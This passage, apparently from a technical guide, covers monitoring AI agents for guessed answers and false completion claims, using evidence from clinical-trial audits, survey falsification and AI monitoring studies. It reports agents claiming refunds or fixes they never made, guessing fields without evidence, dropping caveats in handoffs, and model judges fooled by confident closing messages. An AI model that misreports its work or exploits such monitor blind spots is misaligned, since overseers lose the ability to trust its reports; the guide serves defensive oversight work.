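The company also has to decide whether to keep the baseline count fixed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes that can occur after deployment, including changes to the prompts, the model, its tools and the policy on refusals. A fixed baseline goes out of date when the documents improve, just as the undeterminable share does. If the company recalculates the baseline from the last ten batches, a slow decline in the agent's admissions will lower the baseline too.

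Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed both problems in a simulation of agents that learned from one another. A fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms about normal learning. A moving baseline avoided those alarms and caught an agent that switched from real answers to a fixed phrase within ten steps. When the agent made the same switch over 800 steps, the moving baseline mostly missed it. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

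The company can reduce the problem by updating the parts of the expected-count formula separately. After buying a better scanner, for example, it can lower the undeterminable share and leave the admission rate unchanged. It should change the admission rate only after new results from seeded items, never because recent counts were low. The required rate stays at 95%, so comparing results against it will eventually reveal a slow decline, even if the usual rate has fallen too.

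### Testing many agents

At a 5% false alarm rate, the more agents the company tests, the more false flags it should expect. With 40 agents behaving normally, it should expect two per round, and the chance of at least one is 87%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes the same point about screening a population for suspects. The number of false flags grows with the number of innocent people tested, while the number of real targets may stay very small.

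The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 40 and flag an agent only if its count has a probability below 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false flag in the round below 5% but misses many real changes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The company ranks the agents by the probability of their counts, from lowest to highest, and compares the lowest probability with 1/40 of 5%, the second with 2/40 of 5%, and so on. It then flags every agent up to the last one whose probability is below its limit. Suppose the four lowest probabilities are 0.0004, 0.0020, 0.0031 and 0.0200. The limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so the company flags the first three agents, as long as no later probability is below its limit. The simpler remedy would flag only the first.

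The procedure aims to keep false flags to an average of 5% of all flags. Spyroglou, Řeháková and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol deviation outlier estimation combined with generative AI*, used it with a resampling test on 39,936 clinical trial sites and flagged about 9% as possible under-reporters. Neither correction can fix probabilities that were calculated wrongly. If the company ignores the variation between batches, a normal low count might get a probability of 0.0007 instead of the correct 0.012, and could then be flagged even under the strict limit.

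### How often a flag is right

A test that rarely gives a false alarm can still be wrong most of the time it raises a flag, if real problems are rarer still. Suppose the test catches 70% of bad batches, meaning those in which the agent guessed at many fields it would normally have left open, and falsely flags 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 batches:

| Bad batches | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
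|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one in ten) | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 7 | about 50 | 12% |

The formula behind the last column is

share of flags that are right = base rate × detection rate / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict that an agent is about to do something unethical, uses this formula to report how monitors would perform at realistic base rates. A benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad runs makes a monitor look much more precise than it would be in use. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and falsely flags 5% of human-written ones. If half the essays are AI-written, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are correct.

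The false alarm rate matters just as much. If unmodelled variation between batches raised it from 5% to 10%, the two percentages for the contract batches would fall from 61% to 44% and from 12% to 7%. A company that used the binomial distribution to work out its cut-off could set it too high and wrongly conclude that its agent was often guessing.

Nobody has measured how many batches are bad in ordinary use. The company can estimate it by fully checking a few dozen batches chosen at random, including unflagged ones. It needs to check some unflagged batches anyway, because the test misses 30% of bad batches. If one batch in ten is bad, 30 of the 885 unflagged batches (3.4%) are bad.

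A second low count from the same agent makes a flag more credible. If one batch in a hundred is bad, a second consecutive flag would raise the chance of a real problem from 12% to about 66%. This assumes that a real problem would persist and that the two false alarms would be independent. The second assumption fails if both batches came from a supplier with unusually clean contracts, since the clean contracts would then explain both flags.

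Whether 12% is good enough depends on the costs, as in Chow's rule. If a missed bad batch costs the company 20 times as much as a check, it should check whenever the chance of a problem exceeds 5%, so a flag that is right 12% of the time is worth following up. If a missed batch costs only five times as much, the threshold is 20%, so the company should wait for a second flag or use a stricter cut-off.

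## How the same test works on trial sites and survey interviewers

Drug companies and survey organisations already use versions of this test on people. If a hospital in a drug trial reports very few side effects, its patients may be healthy, or its staff may not be recording problems. If an interviewer's respondents answer every question, the interviewer may be good at the job or may have made up the answers. Researchers in both fields have checked these warning signs against cases where they knew the truth, so they can say how often a low count of side effects or unanswered questions indicates a real problem.

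### Hospitals that report few adverse events

A drug trial usually runs at many hospitals and clinics, called sites. Staff at each site have to report adverse events, the medical problems patients have during the trial, whether or not the drug caused them. If staff leave some out, the drug looks safer than it is. Auditors can visit a site and read the patients' notes, but a large trial has hundreds of sites.

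Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting*, describe simaerep, a free program that helps auditors decide where to look. It tests each site in four steps:

1. It picks a visit number that most of the site's patients have reached (three-quarters of their median number of visits) and drops the patients who haven't got that far.
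2. It calculates the average number of adverse events per remaining patient up to that visit.
3. It draws the same number of patients at random from the whole trial and calculates their average.
4. It repeats the draw many times and counts how often the random group's average is as low as the site's, or lower.

Suppose ten patients at one site had 14 events between them by their eighth visit, while ten random patients typically have about 25. If 150 of 10,000 random groups of ten had 14 or fewer, a total this low would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time.

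The method needs no formula for how events are distributed, and it moves whole patients, so one very ill patient's many events stay together. The contract company could similarly draw 40 contracts at random from everything its agents have processed, add up the admissions, and repeat. Drawing whole contracts accounts for bad scans, any one of which can spoil all five fields.

Three drug companies tested the program separately. Roche simulated trials from a snapshot of its ongoing ones, making one site at a time hide some of its events. It also simulated an ideal trial with 20 similar sites and about 100 expected events at each:

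| Share of events hidden | Sites caught, Roche's portfolio | Sites caught, ideal trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 25% | 21% | 27% |
| 50% | 49% | 98% |
| 75% | 70% | 100% |
| Honest sites falsely flagged | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The test is almost certain to catch a site that hides half of its events when the site should have reported 100, but not when the expected number is small. The contract batches, with about 11 expected admissions each, are closer to the second case. In the earlier calculation, a cut-off of five caught only 35% of batches when the agent's admission rate had halved.

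Boehringer Ingelheim simulated two trials in which honest sites also differed, because reporting rates varied by region and sites joined at different times. In the medium-sized trial, nine of 172 sites hid a quarter of their events. The program flagged eight of them, but it also flagged 66 of the 163 honest sites (40.5%), so only about one flag in nine was correct. In the larger trial, where 80 of 490 sites under-reported, it flagged 70 of them and 61 honest sites.

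The 40.5% is partly due to a lenient cut-off. The team chose the cut-off with a formula that gives equal weight to catching bad sites and not flagging good ones, even though good ones were far more common. Koneswarakantha and colleagues recommend starting from the false alarm rate that the company can follow up.

Merck tested the program on sites from real trials where someone had already recorded a failure to report adverse events. The program caught 20% of those sites, and 71% of the ones with at least ten patients and many visits. Merck did not measure false alarms. In 30% of the cases, the site had reported more events per patient than the trial average, so a test that looks for low counts could not have found it.

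Most of these failures are small, according to Koneswarakantha and colleagues. Staff typically forget to copy a few events from a patient's notes into the database, which hardly changes the total. The 30% therefore doesn't prove that sites were hiding many events behind a high count, but a site could do so. A site with very ill patients might have 60 events where others have 30, leave out 20, and still look unusually conscientious because it reported 40.

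The same can happen with contracts. Suppose an agent gets a batch with many bad scans, honestly marks 15 fields "cannot determine", and never opens six of the contracts, filling their 30 fields with guesses. Because 15 is above the expected 11, a supervisor who looks only at the total will trust this report more than most, but one who checks the log would find the six unopened files.

### Interviewers who leave nothing blank

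In face-to-face surveys, interviewers sometimes invent whole interviews. Real respondents refuse some questions and don't know the answers to others. Researchers therefore expect a falsifier to leave few closed questions blank, since ticking a box takes little effort and too many blanks might attract attention. They expect a falsifier to leave many open questions blank, because answering them means making up text that a supervisor could check by phoning the respondent.

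Walzenbach (2021), in *Do Falsifiers Leave Traces?*, tested both ideas on a German survey about fair pay, in which 44 of 821 interviews were confirmed fakes. Half of the fakes had no unanswered closed questions, compared with 37% of the real interviews, a difference that could easily be chance. About 7% of the interviews with no unanswered closed questions were fake, compared with 5% of all interviews. Missing open answers were more informative. Open answers were entirely missing from 23% of the fakes and 7% of the real interviews, so about 16% of the interviews without any were fake.

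A statistical model that combined several signs caught 22 of the 44 fakes and flagged 20 real interviews. Walzenbach fitted the model to the same interviews it classified, so the model would probably do worse on new ones.

The survey also contained a trap question. During training, interviewers learned that Portugal had the highest income inequality in Europe, but that respondents would usually guess an eastern European country. None of the faked interviews had Portugal as the answer, but very few of the real ones did either, so its absence didn't help identify the fakes.

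The most detailed comparison of such signs comes from a German refugee survey with 98 interviewers, three of whom were known falsifiers. One of them had invented all 289 of her interviews with individuals. In *How to Catch a Falsifier*, Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022) calculated 32 indicators for each interviewer, including interview length, the share of answers in the middle of a scale and the share of closed questions left unanswered.

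Unanswered questions alone were almost useless for detecting falsifiers. For interviews with individuals, this indicator ranked 31st of 32 by how strongly it distinguished falsifiers from honest interviewers. For interviews about households, the falsifiers left more questions blank than their colleagues, the opposite of what was expected.

The indicators worked much better together. The researchers converted each one to a common scale, added them up and flagged anyone more than two standard deviations above the average. This flagged all three falsifiers and two of the 95 honest interviewers, both of whom had done fewer than five interviews. But a stricter cut-off of 2.25 standard deviations missed two of the three falsifiers, including the woman with 289 fakes. Three falsifiers are too few to show which cut-off would work best elsewhere. With a cut-off of 1.75, the combined score still caught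 all three when the researchers left out any single indicator, so it didn't depend on the indicator for unanswered questions.

Evidence from other countries also gives little support to simply counting blanks. *How Worried Should We Be?* (Castorena, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) matched 420 invented interviews from a survey in Venezuela with 420 real ones. The share of missing answers differed on at most 23 of 113 questions, and on none after the strictest corrections for running so many tests. The paper also cites a Nigerian survey in which interviews that failed quality checks had more unanswered questions.

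The Venezuelan interviewers who cheated may have known what a normal number of blanks looked like, because half of them had done at least five real interviews before their first fake. The survey team identified the fakes mainly from audio recordings, location data, timings and photographs from the interviewers' devices. The closest equivalent to these records for an AI agent is its log.

The clue from open questions probably doesn't apply to agents. Inventing a job title is more work for a person than ticking a box, but a language model can produce a plausible clause reference as easily as a one-word answer.

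### A lower limit for radiologists

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have an explicit minimum for how often they should raise a concern by recalling a woman for further tests. Too many recalls cause needless anxiety and expense. The American College of Radiology recommends a recall rate of 5–12%, according to *The Effects of Prior Mammography Screening*. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2015) used the same range in their original criteria in *Criteria for Identifying Radiologists with Acceptable Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance*, and explain that a radiologist who recalls fewer than 5% of women might be missing cancers.

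They then relaxed the limit for radiologists who find enough cancers:

| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | Acceptable recall rate |
|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3–20% |
| 4 to 6 | 3–15% |
| 2.5 to 4 | 5–12% |

For the lower two groups, the criteria also set limits on the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer. Of 486 radiologists, 62% met the new criteria and 40% met the old ones. Six experts agreed on the ranges after looking at data on how radiologists performed, so the limits are informed judgments, not experimental results. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a review of guidelines, describes observational evidence for upper limits on recall, above which extra recalls do more harm than good.

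The company could relax its own minimum in the same way. Three admissions in a batch are less worrying if the agent recently recognised 95% of the seeded gaps than if nobody has tested it.

A minimum rate from one setting can be wrong in another. Dutch radiologists recall only 2.3% of women, which is below even the relaxed American minimum, yet they find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The Dutch programme differs in several ways, including that two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) had 21 of these radiologists score how suspicious each mammogram looked, then used the scores to estimate the effect of changing the recall rate. They estimated that the radiologists would find 0.65 fewer cancers per 1,000 mammograms if each radiologist's rate fell by one percentage point, and 0.29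 more if it rose by one point.

Dutch recall rates were once too low. After a 2005 study found that radiologists were missing cancers they could have caught with few extra false alarms, the programme advised them to raise the rate from 1% to about 2%. The contract company could measure the same trade-off if its agent gave a confidence score for every field and people checked a sample of the answers. It would then know how many errors each additional "cannot determine" prevents, which it can't learn from a minimum rate borrowed from elsewhere.

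### What carries over to agents

Counts are comparable only if the people or agents had similar opportunities to find problems. simaerep compares patients at the same visit number, because a patient one month into a trial has had less time to fall ill than a patient one year in. An agent that received only 20 of its 40 contracts also had fewer chances to find a smudged page, so the company should calculate the expected count from the fields that reached the agent. The company still has to check separately that all 40 contracts arrived and that the agent read them. Otherwise, skipping half the work would halve the expected count and make a short list of admissions look normal.

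The comparison should also allow for the difficulty of the work. *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in a US health survey that compared each interviewer's figures with what census data predicted for the same area. For example, an interviewer in an area where few households have telephones should record more missing telephone numbers. Supervisors then recontacted respondents to check the work of the 83 flagged interviewers and found that three had falsified data. That rate, 3.6%, was about 18 times the 0.2% found when supervisors chose interviewers to check at random, but the checks found no falsification by the other 80 flagged interviewers.

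These follow-up checks rely on evidence outside the report, such as a patient's notes or a respondent's memory. Memory is the weaker of the two. DeMatteis and colleagues mention a 1969 study in which 14 of 100 people who had never been interviewed said they had been. An agent's log and the original scans are better evidence, provided the log is complete and the agent can't change it.

Agents are easier to compare than hospitals. A low count at a hospital may just mean that its patients are healthier, and nobody can test this by sending the same patients through two hospitals. But the company can give the same 40 contracts to two agents. If one leaves 14 fields open and the other leaves two, the difference can't come from the contracts, though someone still has to check which agent was right.

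### When all the peers are low

Comparing people with their peers works only if most peers report properly. simaerep draws its random groups from the same trial, so widespread under-reporting would lower the standard for every site. In the trials that Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim simulated, at most 16% of sites under-reported. Schwanhäuser and colleagues similarly warn that grouping interviewers by their indicators may fail if most of them are falsifiers. In the Venezuelan survey, 46 of 79 interviewers had invented at least one interview.

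A male circumcision programme in Zimbabwe shows how far a whole group's reports can be from the truth. Marongwe, Gonouya and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but verify*, studied six busy sites that had reported moderate or severe complications in 0.07% to 0.6% of operations, well below the usual safety standard of 2%. Expert clinicians then sat in on 585 follow-up appointments and found complications in 27 of the patients (4.6%).

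Of the six sites, the one with the highest reported complication rate had the lowest observed rate, one in 100 appointments. At the site where the experts found the most complications, eight in 100, staff had reported a rate below 0.2%. These counts are small. Patients with complications may also have been more likely to attend, so 4.6% may be too high for the programme as a whole.

Some staff had treated infections with antibiotics, felt confident they had dealt with the problem, and never recorded it, so they had not necessarily meant to hide anything. When the experts compared each site's forms for an earlier three-month period, they found only one site whose forms agreed with one another, and that site had entered zero on all of them.

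Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of this problem. Forty hospitals have different staff, but 40 agents may run the same model, prompt and file reader. If that model enters "30 days" for every smudged notice period, all 40 agents will give few "cannot determine" answers, and each will look normal beside the rest. Comparing the agents could still reveal one with a broken file reader, but it would not reveal a habit they all share.

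Using different models as peers helps only partly. In OverclaimBench, the model with the highest admission rate disclosed 41% of its gaps, so it would look exemplary beside the other models despite omitting most of its gaps. The company therefore needs an outside standard, like the 2% in Zimbabwe. Its standard is the count it requires from labelled contracts, and it uses seeded items and full checks of random batches in place of the visiting experts.

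Shared habits can also make omissions harder to detect by spreading them across many batches. The worst German falsifier invented all her interviews, so she stood out once the researchers combined enough indicators. A model that guesses at one gap in ten will make a few guesses in every batch, and in Roche's simulations the program detected only 6% of the sites that hid a tenth of their events.

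## Following up a flag and combining it with other monitors

When a batch contains too few admissions, the company has to find out why. The contracts may have been easier than usual, the agent may have improved, software may have cut off part of the input, or the agent may have guessed. Five checks can usually distinguish between these explanations.

### Five checks, cheapest first

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
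|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the rows add up to the number assigned? | Some are missing | Something cut off the report, or the agent skipped work |
| 2. Did all the input reach the agent? | A tool dropped or shortened some of it | Software fault |
| 3. Does the log show every file and page? | The agent knew about a file but didn't open it | Skipped work, and an overclaim if the report gives answers for that file |
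| 4. Does every answer have evidence? | The cited page is garbled or lacks the value | Probable guess |
| 5. Can a person settle 20 random answered fields? | Yes, with the same answers | Easier batch |
| | Only with the help of the agent's evidence | Better agent |
| | No | Overconfident agent |

Software can run the first four checks in minutes, so the company may as well run them on every batch. The company then uses the flag only to decide where people should do the fifth check. At six minutes a field, re-checking 20 fields takes two hours, and re-checking all 200 takes 20 hours. If the second check fails, the company should repair the software and rerun the batch before judging the agent.

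In the fourth check, software can confirm that the cited page reached the agent and contains the value, but the evidence may still be about the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested an older version. Similarly, page 9 of a contract may contain a liability cap that a later amendment replaced. For the most important fields, a person should check that the evidence comes from the right document and version.

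In the fifth check, the reviewer works from the same inputs as the agent without seeing its answers. If the reviewer can't settle a field, they then open the evidence the agent cited. The agent may have found the notice period in a cover letter that the reviewer overlooked. If the evidence doesn't settle the field either, the agent guessed, even if its answer later turns out to be right.

Checking 20 random fields is only a rough test. If the agent guessed at 16 of 200 fields, the sample has an 83% chance of including at least one of those guesses. But this agent normally admits only 60% of gaps, so it guesses at about six fields in an ordinary batch, and the sample would include at least one of them about half the time. Finding a single guess is therefore not a sign that anything has changed. The company can learn more by also checking fields from contracts with unreadable pages or missing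 annexes. In its earlier sample, a quarter of such fields were undeterminable, so 20 of them should include about five.

### Two endings for the contract batch

The example began with 40 contracts and 200 fields, none of them marked "cannot determine". The company normally expects about 11 such marks and flags any batch with three or fewer, so it flags this one.

In the harmless version, all 200 rows are there, the tools delivered every page, and the agent opened all 40 files. The log shows that it found the two missing annexes in a shared folder. Every answer cites a readable page. Software finds one unreadable page in the batch, compared with the usual 30 or so. A reviewer is able to answer all 20 sampled fields and gets the same answers as the agent.

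The sample alone would leave some doubt, because it would miss all 16 guesses 17% of the time. But the sample and the drop in unreadable pages together make an easier batch by far the best explanation. A colleague confirms that the archive rescanned its old contracts last month. Following up the flag took two hours, and the company now labels a new sample of the rescanned contracts.

In the other version, the first three checks also find nothing wrong, but 28 pages are unreadable and nobody can find the annexes. The fourth check finds 14 answers that cite unreadable pages. Nine of them are notice periods, all given as "30 days". The reviewer can't settle four of the 20 random fields, and the agent answered all four without usable evidence.

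Four out of 20 is a rough estimate (the 95% interval is 8% to 42%), so the company runs its 50 damaged seeded fields again. The agent marks six of them "cannot determine", down from 30 in the first test. The model's developer had released a new version the week before. The company has people redo every field that depends on an unreadable page or a missing annex. They do the same for all other batches since the update, because some bad batches will have had counts above the cut-off.

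### False success in customer service and personal apps

For some tasks, database records show whether the agent did what it reported. In the June 2026 study, Advani used such records to measure false success, where an agent reports completing a task it did not complete. For example, an airline agent told a customer that it had refunded $686 to their card, but the database contained no refund.

The larger part of the study covers 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with models from eight families. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as false success and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as honest failure. A person who read 200 of the failures agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

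| Setting | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. But the study has only one such setting, with 15 false successes, which isn't enough to establish that the customer's ability to check was the cause. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

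The second part uses AppWorld, in which coding agents carry out tasks in apps for email, payments, shopping and music. An agent that finishes a task writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, and the benchmark separately tests what changed in the apps. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", regardless of the outcome, so their status field carried no information. An agent that never writes "cannot determine" has the same problem.

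Advani therefore analysed only the other two designs. They produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). By the study's counts, about 71% of all "success" entries from these two designs were false. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old, so the rates may not apply to current agents. A company can still use the same test on its own agents. If an agent has never written "fail" on tasks it is known to have failed, its "success" entries are worthless as evidence.

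### Why model judges trusted confident closings

A common way to monitor agents is to have another model read each run and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs, with five prompts each, and used AUROC to measure how reliably they rated false successes as more suspicious than true ones (0.5 is chance). No judge exceeded 0.65. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message, and giving the judge the full task specification did not help.

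The judges seem to have treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. Advani also compared their scores for false successes and honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, but the judges consistently rated the honest failures as more suspicious. An agent that said "I'm unable to process this refund" scored worse than one that falsely said "Your refund has been processed". On contracts, such a judge would work against the missing-admission flag, because it would mark down an honest report that lists 12 unresolved fields and pass one that lists none.

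AppWorld agents wrote no closing message, so the judges saw only their calls to the apps. The judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success, even when the agent had only looked things up. The best AUROC was 0.54.

Other work gives similar reasons for caution. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, three model judges agreed only moderately with experts about whether reports were valid. Anthropic found in 2026 that a monitor in one incident flagged far fewer of a model's actions when it could also read the model's explanations.

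Better instructions might improve the judges. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes testing a monitoring prompt of about 281 lines on 1,094 runs. The most important parts were the instructions on how to reason through a run, the scoring rubric and a worked example. Advani's prompts were much shorter, and the judges were older models, so 0.65 is not an upper limit for model judges.

### Word patterns and reviewers' time

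Advani's simplest detectors did better than the judges. They count words and word pairs in each run, weight the rarer ones more heavily, and learn from labelled examples which patterns accompany false success. On customer-service tasks outside their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a model judge.

A similar classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld using only the sequence of calls, but its task was to separate false successes from honest failures, which anyone can do by reading the status field. It wasn't tested on telling false successes from true ones, so the 0.95 doesn't show how well it would work as a monitor.

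The customer-service results show how the choice of threshold affects reviewers' workload. About 7% of the runs that the classifier had to sort were false successes. Out of 1,000 such runs, it would perform roughly as follows:

| Runs flagged | False successes caught (of 70) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 62 | 31% |

The company finds 36 false successes in the first 50 reviews, 14 in the next 50, and 12 in the next 100. If catching a false success is worth up to five reviews, the company should stop after about 100, because each false success after that takes about eight reviews to find.

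Advani also reports that the classifier caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge at the same flag rate. That comparison understates the judge's performance because nearly half the runs in its test set were false successes. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the better comparison.

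The classifier also has to learn the vocabulary of each job. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the best version scored about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised the score to 0.83. A contract agent that fills in a table writes little text for the classifier to learn from, although its sequence of tool calls might be informative.

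### Checking each claim against the log

FaithDetector, the checker from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), gives a model the agent's report and the log of the work that preceded it. The model picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the log, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on eleven kinds of error that the researchers found in 339 claims that users had challenged. In 69% of those claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

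The researchers compared FaithDetector with a simple request to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, on 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the false claim, while the simple request missed it. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed.

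The results come from public coding sessions, and the researchers excluded claims they could not settle from the records. Their labels may also share some of the detector's mistakes. A checker like this might detect that the agent took "30 days" from a garbled page of a contract, but nobody has tested FaithDetector on contract work.

### Which monitor to use

| Monitor | What it needs | What it is good for | What it misses |
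|---|---|---|---|
| Log check | A complete log | Unopened files and missing pages | Guesses |
| State check | A database or test | Refunds, bookings and other changes | Work that changes no record |
| Word-pattern classifier | Labelled runs of the same kind | Sorting many runs quickly | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
| Claim checker | The report and the log | Specific false claims | Claims the log can't settle |
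| Missing-admission count | Many similar items and measured rates | Widespread guessing without an answer key | A few guesses in a batch |

The company should check the log to find out whether the agent opened contract 37, and query the payments database to find out whether an agent issued a refund. Smyth and colleagues used logs to measure file reading without relying on any model's judgment. A low count of "I cannot determine this" answers is much weaker evidence in both cases. The count is most useful for large batches of similar items, when the log shows that every page arrived but no database contains the right answers.

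Combining monitors helps most when they make different mistakes. Advani's classifier and best judge partly overlapped, and combining them raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. For the contracts, answers that cite unreadable pages are a better second signal. Clean scans can lower the count and cause a false alarm, but they don't produce such answers. A reviewer should start with batches that have both a low count and many answers citing unreadable pages.

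The cut-off for the count depends on how much time reviewers have. With 100 normal batches a month, a cut-off of three admissions would produce up to five false flags, which would take up to ten hours to re-check. A cut-off of five would catch more bad batches but produce about ten false flags, or 20 hours of re-checking. Dealing with problems found late also takes time. In the coding sessions, dealing with a claim after a user had challenged it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, excluding the time users spent between messages.

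The company should also set an upper limit on abstentions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared work between people and agents, records each abstention with a category. It treats too many abstentions as a possible sign of missing tools, incomplete knowledge or unclear policies.

### When one agent drops another's caveats

An admission can also disappear after an agent has made it. Suppose one agent reads the contracts, a second summarises the findings and a third fills in the table. The first reports that the notice period in contract 12 is illegible but might be 30 days. The second shortens this to "30 days (poor scan)", and the third enters "30 days".

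In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe "confidence laundering", in which one agent passes on a doubtful decision as a definite value and the next agent trusts it too much. In their tests, passing on a signal of the uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every receiving model.

Rewriting tends to remove doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested made scientific or medical text more certain when they rewrote it. With medical text, the effect grew over repeated rewrites, and better prompts reduced it but did not eliminate it. Rewriting can also remove restrictions. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes handoffs that keep a fact but drop a phrase such as "for the scheduler only", and *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes summaries that turn an instruction to stop into a caveat.

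The format of a caveat affects whether it survives summarising. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress notes about 60 claims to a very tight word limit. Doubts recorded in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified", survived in 30% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 14% and 41% when the same doubts appeared in brackets. Making the bracketed note longer did not help. Even labelled doubts often disappeared, so it is safer for software to pass the "cannot determine" rows along unchanged than for a model to summarise them.

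The next agent may also ignore a caveat that reaches it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave agents an outdated budget figure and had them approve or reject expenses. Labelling the figure as unverified cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong decisions from 67% to 6%, but GPT-4o-mini was wrong 66% of the time with or without the label. In a related test on access permissions, telling agents to distrust the stored information made them refer every request to a person, even when the information was correct. When three of the models could check an authoritative directory, they decided correctly every time.

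Agents may not make such checks on their own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents representing different people or organisations worked together, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. The same weakness can occur within one company's system. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

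Shekkizhar and colleagues also found false admissions. One legal agent listed an expert report as "not provided" although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. A monitor would count this false abstention as an admission, which, like a miscounted refusal, can hide guesses elsewhere in the batch.

The company can detect lost admissions by comparing the reports at each handoff. If the reading agents mark 12 fields "cannot determine" and the final table contains only two, software can list the ten that disappeared without an expected count. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) suggests how to prevent some of this loss. In its experiments with six models, most of the information loss over several handoffs came from agents summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed most of that loss. The agent that fills in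 the final contract table should therefore work from the reading agents' original rows.

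## How training, prompts and quotas spoil the signal

An agent's admission rate depends partly on what its developer rewarded during training and what the company requests in its prompt. If the developer rewarded reports that look complete, the agent will admit fewer gaps. If the prompt includes a target for admissions, the agent may reach it without recognising any more gaps than before.

### Why guessing pays

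Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. Many graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then earns 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. If the grader also deducts a point for a wrong answer, a guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to abstain. Over 100 such questions, the average totals are:

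| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess every time | Abstain every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | +20 | 0 |
| 0.25 points | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | −60 | 0 |
| 9 points | −700 | 0 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response when a grader gives full marks for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined grade this way.

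OpenAI's announcement of the paper (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column adds the score each model would get with a one-point penalty:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that such rankings push developers to build models that guess. Training can create the same incentive in an agent that extracts contract terms, if each field was compared with an answer key and "cannot determine" got no credit. Entering "30 days" for a smudged notice period would sometimes have earned a point.

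### Agents that seek the appearance of success

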